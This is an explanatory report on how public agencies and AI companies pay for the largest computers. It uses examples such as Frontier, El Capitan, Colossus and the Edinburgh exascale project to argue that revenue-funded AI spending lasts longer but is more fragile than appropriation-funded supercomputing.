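# Government-funded supercomputers and revenue-funded AI clusters: which kind of spending lasts

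## Two ways of paying for the largest computers

A supercomputer is one of the largest computers of its time. The buyers have usually been public agencies, which wanted the machines for science or defence, such as simulating the climate or the ageing of nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy owns Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Since 1993, a public list called the TOP500 has ranked supercomputers by how fast they solve large systems of linear equations.

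An AI cluster is a large set of AI chips on one site, linked so that they can train or run AI models together. AI chips are processors designed to multiply big tables of numbers at low precision, which is most of what an AI model does. Companies own nearly all of the largest clusters. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened the well-known Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024.

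Government supercomputers and company AI clusters differ more clearly in who pays for them than in their hardware. Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, had 27,648 Nvidia graphics processors of a type that companies also bought for AI, and in 2019 it was the leading AI system as well as a supercomputer. An agency needs an appropriation, which is a legislature's legal permission to spend a stated sum, usually for one year. A company pays out of business revenue, borrows, or sells shares to investors. Each of these two ways of paying is a spending regime, a set of rules about who decides on a purchase, what justifies it, what limits it and what happens when money is short.

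The computation used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of that increase to larger machines. If larger machines need larger budgets, the future of AI computing depends partly on which funders can keep raising theirs.

### Spending and performance per dollar

A simple identity ties computing power to money:

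computing power = spending × performance per dollar

Performance per dollar is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. A machine's total speed is the hardware budget multiplied by performance per dollar, so a buyer who doubles the budget in a year when each dollar buys 30% more speed gets a machine 2.6 times as fast. Spending-led growth is growth that comes from spending more rather than from getting more speed per dollar.

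Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI systems grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and March 2025, while their hardware cost, after inflation, grew 1.9× a year. Dividing the first rate by the second, each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much speed as the year before. (Their direct fit for performance per dollar gives 1.36×, which differs slightly because they fitted each trend separately.) On a logarithmic scale, where growth in spending and growth in speed per dollar add up to growth in speed, spending accounts for about 70% of the total. If budgets had stayed flat and nothing else had changed, speed would have doubled roughly every two and a half years instead of every nine months. Over six years, it would have grown by a factor of about 5 instead of about 240.

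"Nothing else changed" is an assumption. The identity is true by definition, but its two terms can affect each other. A surge in orders can raise chip prices, and it can also fund the design of better chips, so a budget freeze might slow the gain in performance per dollar too.

Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, TOP500 entries and records of notable AI models for systems that had AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at the time. They found 501 from 2019 to early 2025, kept 389 after removing duplicates, planned systems and doubtful cases, and fitted the growth rates to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. They estimate that they captured only 10–20% of the capacity that fits their definition, and coverage was uneven, with about 43% of Meta's chips and none of Apple's. They used the owner's published price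 where there was one. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by a market price, added allowances for servers and networking, and subtracted 15% as a bulk discount. They expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases. Such errors affect a growth rate less than they affect any single price, provided they don't drift over time.

Comparing the record holders at the start and end of the period gives a rougher version of the same calculation. Summit ran at 3.46 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s (basic arithmetic operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers) and cost about $200 million. A footnote in the study mistakenly gives a speed ten times higher. Colossus reached 1.98 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s in March 2025, with hardware worth about $7 billion. Speed rose 57-fold and cost 35-fold, so performance per dollar rose only 1.6-fold in about six years. The gain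 is this small partly because Oak Ridge reportedly got close to half off Summit's graphics processors. The regression over 57 systems is a better guide to the trend, but in both calculations higher spending contributed more to the increase in speed than better performance per dollar did.

### The largest clusters in late 2026

Colossus has since dropped well down the ranking. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In late November 2026 it ranked Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second site in Memphis, first, with the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a yardstick. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, came second with 1.019 million. Epoch AI counts whole sites, which may host several clusters, so these numbers are upper limits for any one cluster.

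Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana at $39.3 billion in October and that of Abilene at $31.2 billion in November. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives a cost of $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 in June, when the site held 1.112 million H100 equivalents, and projects $58 billion for early 2027. These are full capital costs, covering both facility and hardware. The comparable figure for the first Colossus is therefore the $10.5 billion that Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives for February 2025, when the site held 200,000 H100 equivalents, rather than $7 billion. From the first site to the second, computing power rose 5.6-fold in sixteen months, as spending rose by a factor of 3.4 and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.6. Spending again accounts for about 70% of the growth.

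That is faster than Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation, which had the leading system at 500,000 H100 equivalents in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the single-site record has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024. This rate is uncertain because it rests on only ten record-setting observations, and simulated measurement errors moved it between 2.3× and 5.1×. Epoch AI also expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The record grows in irregular jumps, so several months without a new one are weak evidence that the money has run out.

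### Companies and public agencies compared

Pilz and colleagues also sorted the systems in their dataset by owner. The speed of the leading company systems grew 2.7× a year, while that of the leading public systems, owned by governments and universities, grew 1.9×. A gap that wide would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.022). The public share of all computing power in the dataset fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do, so the true public share may be lower still. A university can also rent time on a company's chips, so the owner of a system is not always its user.

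Epoch AI estimates that total public computing capacity grew 1.8× a year in this period, while private capacity grew 2.7× a year. At those rates, the ratio of private to public capacity rises by about half each year.

The price gap is larger. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines in the study, cost $600 million each, less than a tenth of what the hardware for Colossus cost. But El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's speed, so on these estimates the laboratory got about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as xAI did. National laboratories negotiate large discounts, and the Colossus figure is rough. El Capitan has about 3% of the speed that Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

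Applying the identity to each sector shows where the public machines lost ground. The study reports these trends for each system's fastest number format:

| Growth per year, leading systems, 2019 to March 2025 | Company-owned | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost | 2.05× | 1.38× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.47× | 1.51× |

Public buyers enjoyed about the same improvement per dollar as companies. They fell behind because their spending grew more slowly.

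Growth rates alone can't show whether agencies' spending grew more slowly because they were unable to pay more or because they had no reason to. A fixed budget cap would hardly allow growth of 38% a year, and the price of a flagship tripled between Summit and Frontier before staying level for El Capitan. An agency might also stop at $600 million because its scientists have no pressing use for a machine that costs ten times as much. Pilz and colleagues emphasize a change of purpose, from scientific instruments to industrial machines that do commercially valuable work.

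### The two spending regimes

The table shows each regime in its pure form. The procurement ceiling is the highest price an agency can in practice pay for one machine, given its appropriations and other duties. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment.

| | Public agency buying a supercomputer | Company building an AI cluster |
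|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Legislators vote the money; the agency chooses the machine | Executives and the board; lenders and investors decide how much outside money is on offer |
| What justifies the purchase | A scientific or defence mission | Expected revenue, and the risk of losing business to rivals |
| What limits it | The procurement ceiling | Operating cash flow, plus whatever lenders and shareholders will add |
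| What happens in a shock | The agency delays or trims the next machine | The company cuts new orders, and may struggle to refinance old ones |

The sums in the right-hand column are already far larger than any in the left. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) projects combined capital expenditure above $700 billion in 2026 for five hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

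Hyperscalers invest partly for the revenue they expect, but *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) points out that their capital spending is also partly defensive. A company that holds back may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. Defensive spending can continue through poor returns as long as rivals keep spending. It could also stop at several companies at about the same time, because each is responding to the others' spending.

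The company that owns a cluster may also depend on another company's money. In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic signed up for all the capacity of the first Colossus, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI's return on that site now depends on Anthropic's ability to pay.

### The argument and its rival

The case for expecting AI spending to outrun the older pattern has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agency budgets capped the growth of supercomputers.
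2. AI clusters draw on money that grows with revenue and with expectations of revenue.
3. So spending on AI clusters can grow for longer than spending on supercomputers did.

Testimony as well as data supports premise 1. Pilz and colleagues write that the government-funded projects behind the TOP500 "only slowly increased in budgets". Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, recall that scientific computing used to drive innovation by buying the earliest and largest machines, but write that today "that is no longer possible, especially under current procurement models". All three are long-standing figures in supercomputing, but they are also arguing for new public funding, which gives them some reason to stress how little the present arrangements can do.

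Premise 2 rests on a feedback loop that Pilz and colleagues describe, in which investment pays for better clusters, better clusters produce more capable AI, and more capable AI attracts users and further investment. A public laboratory has no such loop. A discovery on Frontier may help Oak Ridge's case before Congress, but it doesn't generate revenue for the next machine.

The conclusion assumes that money is what would otherwise stop the growth, but the premises don't state this and it may not be true. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if the trends in their data continue, the leading system of 2030 will have hardware worth $200 billion and will need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They think the money could be found and expect electricity to be the main constraint. Dongarra and colleagues also expect energy and carbon to limit the largest AI sites. A company with ample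 funds can still wait years for a grid connection. The conclusion is therefore safest as a claim about finance, that the companies would run out of money later than an agency would, even if another limit stops the growth first.

Revenue-funded spending may not last, because money invested in expectation of revenue can disappear if those expectations fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes investments of hundreds of billions of dollars as a bet on uncertain returns, and says companies may cut back sharply if the revenue fails to appear. Growth in training computation, now about fivefold a year, would then slow substantially. Pilz and colleagues also think all of the trends ultimately depend on AI applications producing enough economic value to justify the cost. Cuts in investment can lead to further cuts, because AI then improves more slowly, attracts fewer new users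 and gives companies less reason to invest.

### How spending can be both lasting and fragile

The two conclusions can both be true because they answer different questions. Spending growth is lasting if it can continue for many years before a limit stops it, while spending is fragile if a plausible shock would cut it sharply. How far off the limit is and how much a shock would cut spending can vary separately.

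Two imaginary buyers, a government agency and a company, each spend $1 billion this year. The agency raises its spending by 10% a year until it reaches a ceiling of $1.5 billion in the fifth year, and its spending is never cut by more than a tenth. Its growth isn't lasting, but its spending isn't fragile either. The company doubles its spending every year and could finance up to $64 billion, which allows six years of growth. In each of those years, though, there is a one-in-six chance that investors lose confidence and spending falls by three-quarters, so the chance of getting through all six years without such a fall is only about a third. The company's spending is therefore fragile, even though its growth is lasting by the definition above.

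If the shock comes after four years, spending drops from $16 billion to $4 billion. This severely hurts the company's suppliers and lenders, but the company still spends well above anything the agency ever will. The long-run effect depends on whether growth resumes. If investors only panicked, two more doublings bring spending back to $16 billion, and the shock has delayed growth by a few years. If they learned that the clusters don't earn enough to cover their cost, the $64 billion limit was wrong, because it assumed revenue that isn't coming.

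## How an agency buys a supercomputer, and what caps the price

The US Department of Energy takes about six years to buy a flagship supercomputer, and it names a price range near the start. It bought both Frontier and El Capitan through a single procurement, CORAL-2, which it opened in April 2018. (CORAL stands for the Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore, the three laboratories involved.) The department wanted exascale computers, which can perform at least 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second on 64-bit numbers, the precision that most physical simulation needs.

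### From mission need to delivery

An agency first has to state a need that its existing machines can't meet. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the weapons, relies on simulation to judge whether they still work. A full simulation of one weapon took 259 days on Sierra, Livermore's previous flagship, and NNSA expected it to take 16 to 32 days on Sierra's successor, El Capitan. Livermore made its case in a mission-need document in November 2017.

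NNSA policy then calls for an analysis of alternatives, which compares the possible ways to meet the need and their costs. In *High-Performance Computing* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found serious faults in this step. NNSA had decided to buy a supercomputer before the analysis began, and the cost estimates were incomplete. The contractor that runs Livermore did the analysis itself, although policy required someone independent. It seems unlikely that anyone chose $600 million by comparing what machines at $300 million or $1.2 billion could do.

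The Department of Energy asks Congress for money each year, and its 2019 request included $636 million for supercomputing programmes. It invited bids before Congress had decided on the request. The department's *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018) gives a range of $400–600 million for each of at least two machines. A possible third would bring the total to $1.8 billion, all of it subject to appropriations. According to Nextgov's *DOE commits to more exascale*, no funding was yet available for any of them.

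Once the price range is public, vendors compete on how powerful a machine they can offer within it. CORAL-2 asked for at least 1.3 exaflops (1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second) and for designs that the laboratories could scale up or down to fit their budgets. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* describes this as a general habit among governments and universities, which get what they can for a set budget, while cloud companies look for the best ratio of performance to price. Better chips therefore mostly increase the speed of a publicly funded machine and seldom lower its price. In July 2020, for example, NNSA changed the El Capitan contract to get a much faster machine at no extra cost.

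The chips for a flagship supercomputer usually don't exist when the vendor signs, so the agency also pays for development. In 2019, Livermore's contractor gave Cray one contract for research and development, with a ceiling of $105 million, and another for building El Capitan, with a ceiling of $523 million. NNSA planned to split the development contract about evenly with the department's Office of Science. Cray would be paid in instalments as it reached 105 milestones, and by August 2020 it had reached ten and received $11.3 million. NNSA could still cancel at a "go or no-go" decision scheduled for February 2022. It planned to have the machine in full classified use by March 2024, more than six years after the mission-need document.

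Laboratories pay for the finished machine in one of two ways. Livermore planned to use direct funding, setting aside money from each year's appropriation. Oak Ridge uses lease-to-own financing, in which a finance company puts up the money and the laboratory repays it in instalments until it owns the machine. Oak Ridge plans to do the same for Discovery, Frontier's successor, which it expects to receive in 2028. In January 2026, it asked lenders about financing $350–450 million over roughly five years at a fixed interest rate (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026).

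### Why the price has a ceiling

A computing facility's yearly budget limits the price of the machine it can lease, as Discovery shows. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, five equal yearly payments on $350–450 million come to $81–104 million each. That fits the rule of thumb in Lockwood's *SC'25 recap* (2025) that financing a leading scientific machine takes about $100 million a year. The Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2027, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, includes $265 million for Oak Ridge's computing facility, $10 million less than in 2026. Discovery's lease would take 30–40% of that, and the facility also has to pay for staff, electricity, maintenance and the running of Frontier.

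On the same terms, $7 billion of hardware, about what the first Colossus contained, would cost $1.6 billion a year. The department's entire computing research programme has a budget of $1.1 billion, which includes funding for three large computing centres, a national research network, and grants in mathematics and computer science.

A company could put rental income toward such a lease. Oak Ridge gives most of its computing time away to projects that reviewers choose on merit. A machine ten times larger would produce more science but no more income, so the laboratory would need a larger appropriation every year while it kept machines of that size. Unless Congress increases the agency's total budget, the money has to come from the agency's other work.

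The Office of Science's entire budget is small by the standards of AI companies. The House Science Committee puts it at $8.24 billion for fiscal 2025, which pays for Frontier and Aurora (Argonne's exascale machine) as well as particle accelerators, fusion experiments, materials research and much other work at ten national laboratories and many universities. Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by June 2026, more than four times that budget. The comparison is a little unfair, because SpaceXAI spread its spending over more than one year and NNSA pays for El Capitan from a separate account. But the hardware of the first Colossus alone was worth 85% of the Office of Science's yearly budget.

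The department's request for 2027 is an example of this trade-off. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, reports that the request would cut the Office of Science by 13% and give a new AI and quantum office $1.2 billion, mainly for three AI supercomputers. The $1.2 billion would come from funds Congress had approved for hydrogen projects. The House's spending bill gave the new office nothing, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

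Most of the evidence suggests that scientists could use a larger machine than $600 million buys, so a lack of demand probably doesn't explain the limit. In the two main programmes that allocate time on the department's largest scientific machines, researchers recently asked for three and five times as much as was available. GAO found that designers at the weapons laboratories sometimes run cruder simulations to save time, and that NNSA expected El Capitan to reduce its shortage of computing power but not end it.

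These figures may overstate demand, because users don't pay for their time and so have little reason to ask for less. A shortage of computing also doesn't show that the department needs one larger computer, since two machines at $600 million each would shorten the queue too. GAO's *Information Technology* (1998) found that fewer than 5% of the jobs on the department's largest supercomputers in 1997 used more than half of the machine. That figure is old, but the distinction still matters, because there is a better case that money limits the department's total computing than that it limits the size of its biggest machine.

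Electricity also sets a limit. CORAL-2 capped each machine at 40 megawatts, with 20–30 preferred. According to The Next Platform's *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals*, 40 megawatts was the most the laboratories could deliver to one machine and about the most they could afford to run. Oak Ridge couldn't have paid the power bill for a machine ten times the size of Frontier, even if the machine itself had been free.

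### What the prices show

If agency budgets capped the growth of supercomputers, as premise 1 has it, the prices of flagship machines should have stayed flat or risen slowly. The Next Platform has collected prices going back to the Cray-1, the machine that created the supercomputer market, and adjusted the older ones for inflation:

| Machine | Year | Price, millions of 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|
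| Cray-1 | 1977 | 36.8 |
| Cray X-MP/48 | 1986 | 46 |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 72 |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 140 |
| Jaguar | 2008 | 215 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | about 600 |

The real price rose 16-fold over the 47 years from the first row to the last, or about 6% a year. The series is rough because its compilers picked flagships by hand and estimated some of the prices in their larger list. But over so long a span, even an error of a factor of two at either end would change the annual rate by only about 1.5 percentage points.

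Over shorter periods, the growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Oak Ridge paid $99 million for Titan in 2012, $205 million for Summit in 2018 and $600 million for Frontier, which entered the TOP500 in 2022. The price therefore rose 20% a year before inflation, much faster than one would expect under a cap. But Titan was unusually cheap, partly because Oak Ridge built it by upgrading Jaguar and kept the old cabinets. The real price at Oak Ridge rose about 8% a year when measured from Jaguar.

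Supercomputer prices at the weapons laboratories did not rise steadily. GAO lists Trinity at $187 million, Sierra at $171 million and Crossroads at $115 million. El Capitan cost $600 million, more than the other three combined.

So most of the recent increase came in one jump, when the department moved to exascale machines. The cause was political, since exascale computing had become a national goal under the National Strategic Computing Initiative of 2015. The government committed about $2.2 billion to it between fiscal 2016 and 2020, according to HPCwire's *GAO Assesses National Strategic Computing Initiative Progress* (2021). The jump also explains most of the 38% yearly growth that Pilz and colleagues found in the hardware cost of leading public systems. Their data start in 2019, when Summit was the leading machine, and end just after El Capitan arrived, so they include the jump but little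 of the slower growth in the decades before it.

Since then the price has stopped rising. The department paid about 20% more for Frontier and El Capitan than it first budgeted, which put both at the top of the CORAL-2 range. The Next Platform had read that Discovery might cost $500 million, but guessed $4 billion based on how many chips it thought the machine would need. A few months later, Oak Ridge's request to lenders was for $350–450 million, which is much closer to the lower figure. If Discovery does cost around $500 million, it will be cheaper than Frontier even before adjusting for inflation. But two machines are weak evidence for a plateau, and another national goal could end it.

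The procurement ceiling is therefore best understood as nearly fixed for any one purchase but rising between purchases, slowly on average and sometimes in jumps. Premise 1 is true if "capped" means this, but false if it means that the price cannot grow. A price that rises 6% a year doubles in about twelve years, whereas the hardware cost of the leading AI systems doubled about every thirteen months up to 2025. At that rate, the cost of the leading AI system grows about 25-fold in the five years that an agency may wait between naming a price range and taking delivery.

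### When a machine costs more than planned

A price ceiling might exist only because nobody has tried to exceed it. Three troubled projects are a better test, because in each one the builder ran into problems that more public money might have solved.

The first was Blue Waters, a machine for academic research at the University of Illinois. In 2007 the university chose IBM to build it, and the National Science Foundation provided a grant of $208 million. IBM ended the contract in August 2011. IBM and the university's supercomputing centre, NCSA, said in a joint statement that the technology had become more complex and required much more money and engineering from IBM than the company had expected. The two had discussed ways to continue but failed to agree, so IBM returned the money and NCSA returned the equipment.

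The Next Platform puts the cost of IBM's design at $1.5 billion, without saying where the figure comes from. Three months later Cray took over for $188 million, an eighth of that. Mercer (2011) of the Associated Press reported that the whole project would still cost about $300 million, including roughly $100 million from the university and the state of Illinois. The funders kept their budget and accepted a different machine. This doesn't prove that the foundation couldn't have paid IBM more, since any buyer with a signed contract would have resisted doing so. But nobody seems to have considered finding even a few hundred million dollars more for what would have been one of the most advanced computers in the world.

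Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, is a messier case because its price ceiling rose. Intel originally agreed to deliver a 180-petaflop (0.18-exaflop) machine by 2018 for $200 million. Intel then abandoned the planned processor, and a 2019 redesign raised the price to $500 million for more than one exaflop. The ceiling rose only because Aurora had become an exascale machine, like Frontier. It arrived in 2023, five years later than first planned.

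In late 2021 Intel announced a $300 million write-off in the division that sells to the government. Intel plainly bore a large part of the cost of Aurora's delay, but what Argonne finally paid is unclear. AnandTech's *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings* took the write-off for a penalty over Aurora, in effect a partial refund, and The Next Platform subtracts it from the machine's price to get $200 million. This goes further than the evidence, because The Next Platform also quotes Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, who blamed accounting rules and the structure of the contract and expected Intel to reverse some of the charge the following year.

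The ceiling limits what an agency pays, which can be well below what the machine costs to develop and build. Vendors have accepted losses, presumably for the prestige and for technology they could sell elsewhere, but they may not keep doing so. The Next Platform reported in 2021 that Intel no longer wanted to lead contracts of this size, and a chip maker with strong demand from AI companies has less reason to subsidise a laboratory. If vendors stop absorbing losses, agencies will get less computing under the same ceiling.

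Fugaku, Japan's flagship, cost more than $600 million, so that ceiling is specific to American machines. The usual figure for Fugaku is $1 billion, which *Fugaku (supercomputer)*, an encyclopedia entry, gives as the total for the programme. The Japanese science ministry's accounts support that total. MEXT's *情報科学技術に関する研究開発課題の事後評価結果* (2022) puts public spending at ¥107.8 billion between fiscal 2014 and 2020, or about $1 billion at the exchange rates of the time. This includes about ¥11 billion for application software and another ¥12 billion for the early years of development, when a new processor was designed. Manufacturing and installing Fugaku cost ¥84 billion over three years, or roughly $770 million, which is still more than El Capitan cost.

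Japan has its own ceiling and has kept to it more strictly. The government planned to spend about ¥110 billion on Fugaku. When chip manufacturing progress fell behind schedule worldwide in 2016, the project changed its timeline but kept its budget and performance targets. Tom's Hardware reports a development budget of just over ¥110 billion for the successor, FugakuNEXT, which should start up around 2030. The two budgets are nearly the same in yen, although the machines are about ten years apart. The newer budget looks smaller in dollars, at $740 million, because the yen has weakened.

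### Why growth on the TOP500 slowed

People also cite the TOP500 as evidence of a cap, because performance on the list has grown much more slowly since the 2010s than before. Pilz and colleagues point to slow budget growth, but Erich Strohmaier, who has long co-authored the list, was more cautious. When he presented the November 2025 edition, he said growth had slowed "tremendously" but "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason for that". Lockwood, who works for a data-storage company and earlier worked at Microsoft, recorded the remark.

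Slow budget growth alone is a poor explanation for the slowdown, because budgets also grew slowly before it. Real prices rose between 6% and 11% a year from ASCI Red in 1997 to the two flagships of 2008, and between 7% and 10% a year from then to El Capitan, depending on which 2008 machine is used. Annual price growth therefore fell by at most about four percentage points, far too little to produce a change that Strohmaier would call tremendous.

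Slower progress in chips fits the timing better. MEXT blames it for Fugaku's change of schedule and for delays to American and Chinese supercomputers, and says that by 2022 further gains were becoming hard to get. The effect is stronger on the TOP500 than elsewhere because machines on the list are ranked by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, while chip makers now put most of their effort into the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The Next Platform expects a dollar to buy considerably less 64-bit speed from the chips' standard arithmetic units in the machines after El Capitan.

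The list is also incomplete, partly because China has stopped submitting its machines. According to The Next Platform, two Chinese systems passed one exaflop on the TOP500's benchmark in early 2021, when the official leader was Fugaku at 0.44. If China had submitted them, the list would have reached one exaflop a year earlier. Unless China has since built much larger machines in secret, growth since then would look even slower, because El Capitan reaches only about 1.8 exaflops. The missing company systems matter more. By Nvidia's specifications, 100,000 H100s have a peak speed of about 6.7 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, more than twice El Capitan's peak. A complete list would probably show little slowdown at the top, but only because it would include machines that public budgets didn't pay for.

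Supercomputing centres may also have to wait for new chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips had been shipping in volume for most of a year before they began to appear on the list in November 2025. Strohmaier suggested that the centres were uneasy about them, while Lockwood's explanation is that AI companies had ordered first and science was "second in line". JUPITER became Europe's first exascale machine that same month, using a type of chip already three years old. This delay can't have started the slowdown, which began years before the AI boom, but it may be prolonging it. The wait also depends partly on money, since a buyer with $10 billion would probably get chips sooner than one with $500 million.

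Slow budgets probably matter most when chips improve slowly. Public and company buyers have had about the same yearly gain in performance per dollar, but when chip improvement slowed, companies could compensate by spending more. Agencies could not, so their machines improved more slowly too.

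## How steady public money for supercomputers has been

A laboratory can plan around a fixed budget if the money comes every year. Large publicly funded supercomputer programmes have nearly always survived, but the size of their purchases has varied a lot, and their delivery dates have been even less reliable.

### Programmes that outlast governments

Lockwood writes that scientific computing centres have received a new machine "every five years or so" and have taken for granted that another would follow. Oak Ridge has kept close to that schedule. It will have replaced its flagship four times between Jaguar in 2008 and Discovery, due in 2028, at intervals of four to six years.

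Five years is also about how long a supercomputer is worth running. Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, kept its ASCI Red machine for a decade, which Sandia Lab News (2024) calls twice the typical lifetime. If a centre hasn't replaced its machine after six or seven years, the machine is usually outdated, and the funder has to either buy a new one or let the centre decline.

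The nuclear weapons programme is the best example of a mission that outlasts governments. In 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would maintain its arsenal without explosive testing (Russell, 2015, *'ASCI' Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*). The Energy Department set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to develop the simulations this required. NNSA's *ASC 25 year Accomplishments Report* (2022) traces the present programme, since renamed ASC, to that initiative. The White House has changed parties five times since 1995, and the programme has survived each change and bought El Capitan. A president who cancelled it would have to resume testing or accept more doubt about whether the weapons work.

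The main civilian science centres have also lasted, although civilian science has a weaker reason to keep buying supercomputers. NERSC, the Energy Department's centre for unclassified research, celebrated its 25th anniversary in 1999 (Simon, 2002, *Facts and Wishful Thinking about the Future of Supercomputing*) and is still running.

Long-lived centres are easier to notice than programmes that ended. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), an expert committee's study of American supercomputing, lists several of those programmes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built up expertise in supercomputer design in the 1980s and 1990s and then let it wither. NASA stopped supporting many of its software projects, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) assembled research teams in the early 1990s but had no programme to keep them together. Public funding has therefore been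 much steadier for large centres with a clear mission than for supercomputing research as a whole.

### Budgets that shift between agencies

A government supercomputing programme can lose half its funding without being cancelled. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *How the United States Can Increase*, the Energy Department's funding for high-performance computing rose from $277 million in 2010 to $538 million in 2019, in constant dollars, while NSF's fell from $325 million to $167 million. If both series adjust for inflation, the two agencies' combined funding rose by 17%, or less than 2% a year. That total was fairly steady, but it didn't help researchers who depended on NSF. The Center, a think tank, wanted Congress to spend $10 billion on supercomputing over five years, so it had some interest in presenting the existing budgets as inadequate.

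Swings in public funding can be dangerous for suppliers. About 80% of Cray's sales in 2003 were to the US government. The following year, a smaller defence appropriation and a delay to a project at Oak Ridge sharply reduced the company's revenue. The National Research Council says it fell from more than $100 million to less than $20 million, but its source is an article from July 2004, so the second figure can't cover the whole year.

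The people who spoke to the committee complained repeatedly about unstable funding. Many of them depended on that funding, but the committee's explanations for the instability don't rely only on their complaints. Officials change jobs, and their successors have other priorities. Agencies like to start new programmes, and sometimes they drop an old one without finding it another sponsor. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but together they can break up a field that took a decade to build.

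Delivery dates slip even when the money is secure, because of chip problems like those that delayed Aurora and Fugaku. Politics also causes delays, as it did in Edinburgh.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh to host the country's first exascale computer. The government promised £800 million for the machine, which was due to start up in 2025. The university spent £31 million on a new wing to house it.

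After Labour won the general election of July 2024, the new government said on 2 August that it would not provide £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had announced for technology and AI projects, including the Edinburgh supercomputer. The science department told DCD, a news outlet for the data-centre industry, that it faced "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". Villegas (2025) reports in *UK Government U-turn on Edinburgh supercomputer project* that the two parties have argued ever since about which of them was to blame.

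If Labour's account is right, the £800 million had been promised but not yet budgeted. The US Energy Department took a similar risk with CORAL-2, and Congress later funded Frontier and El Capitan. But vendors and universities can't tell in advance which promises will be funded.

The University of Edinburgh's vice-chancellor, Peter Mathieson, lobbied ministers to restore the funding, and they did so ten months after the cancellation. The new sum is up to £750 million, according to *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025) from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. EPCC's *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) reports that construction began in June 2026 and that the site should be finished in autumn 2027.

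The restored budget is 6% smaller than the original, before inflation, and the machine will start up at least two years late. The target is still roughly what it was before the cancellation, a computer 50 times as powerful as ARCHER2, the current national machine. One might have expected two years of progress in chips to raise it. The final machine may beat the target, but so far British scientists have no promise of extra speed in return for the wait.

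EPCC also cites an independent estimate that ARCHER2 produced £8 of benefit to the British economy for every £1 invested. Even if the estimate is right, most of that benefit goes to companies, patients and other users, so it doesn't help the science department balance its budget. A large social return therefore does little to protect a supercomputer when ministers need savings quickly.

### The Genesis Mission's first budget

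The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double scientific productivity with AI within a decade, and put the Energy Department in charge. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs it, calls it "a decade-long endeavor", but Congress decides its funding one year at a time.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion that the Energy Department requested for its new AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices. That is 39% of the request, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same activities.

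The fiscal year began on 1 October without a budget for the department. Congress had passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies at the previous year's level of spending. The resolution expires on 11 December. Kalra (2026) reported in *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms* that Congress had put off the larger argument over funding until after the midterm elections, whose outcome was likely to shape the final package. The Democrats won the House and take control of it on 3 January.

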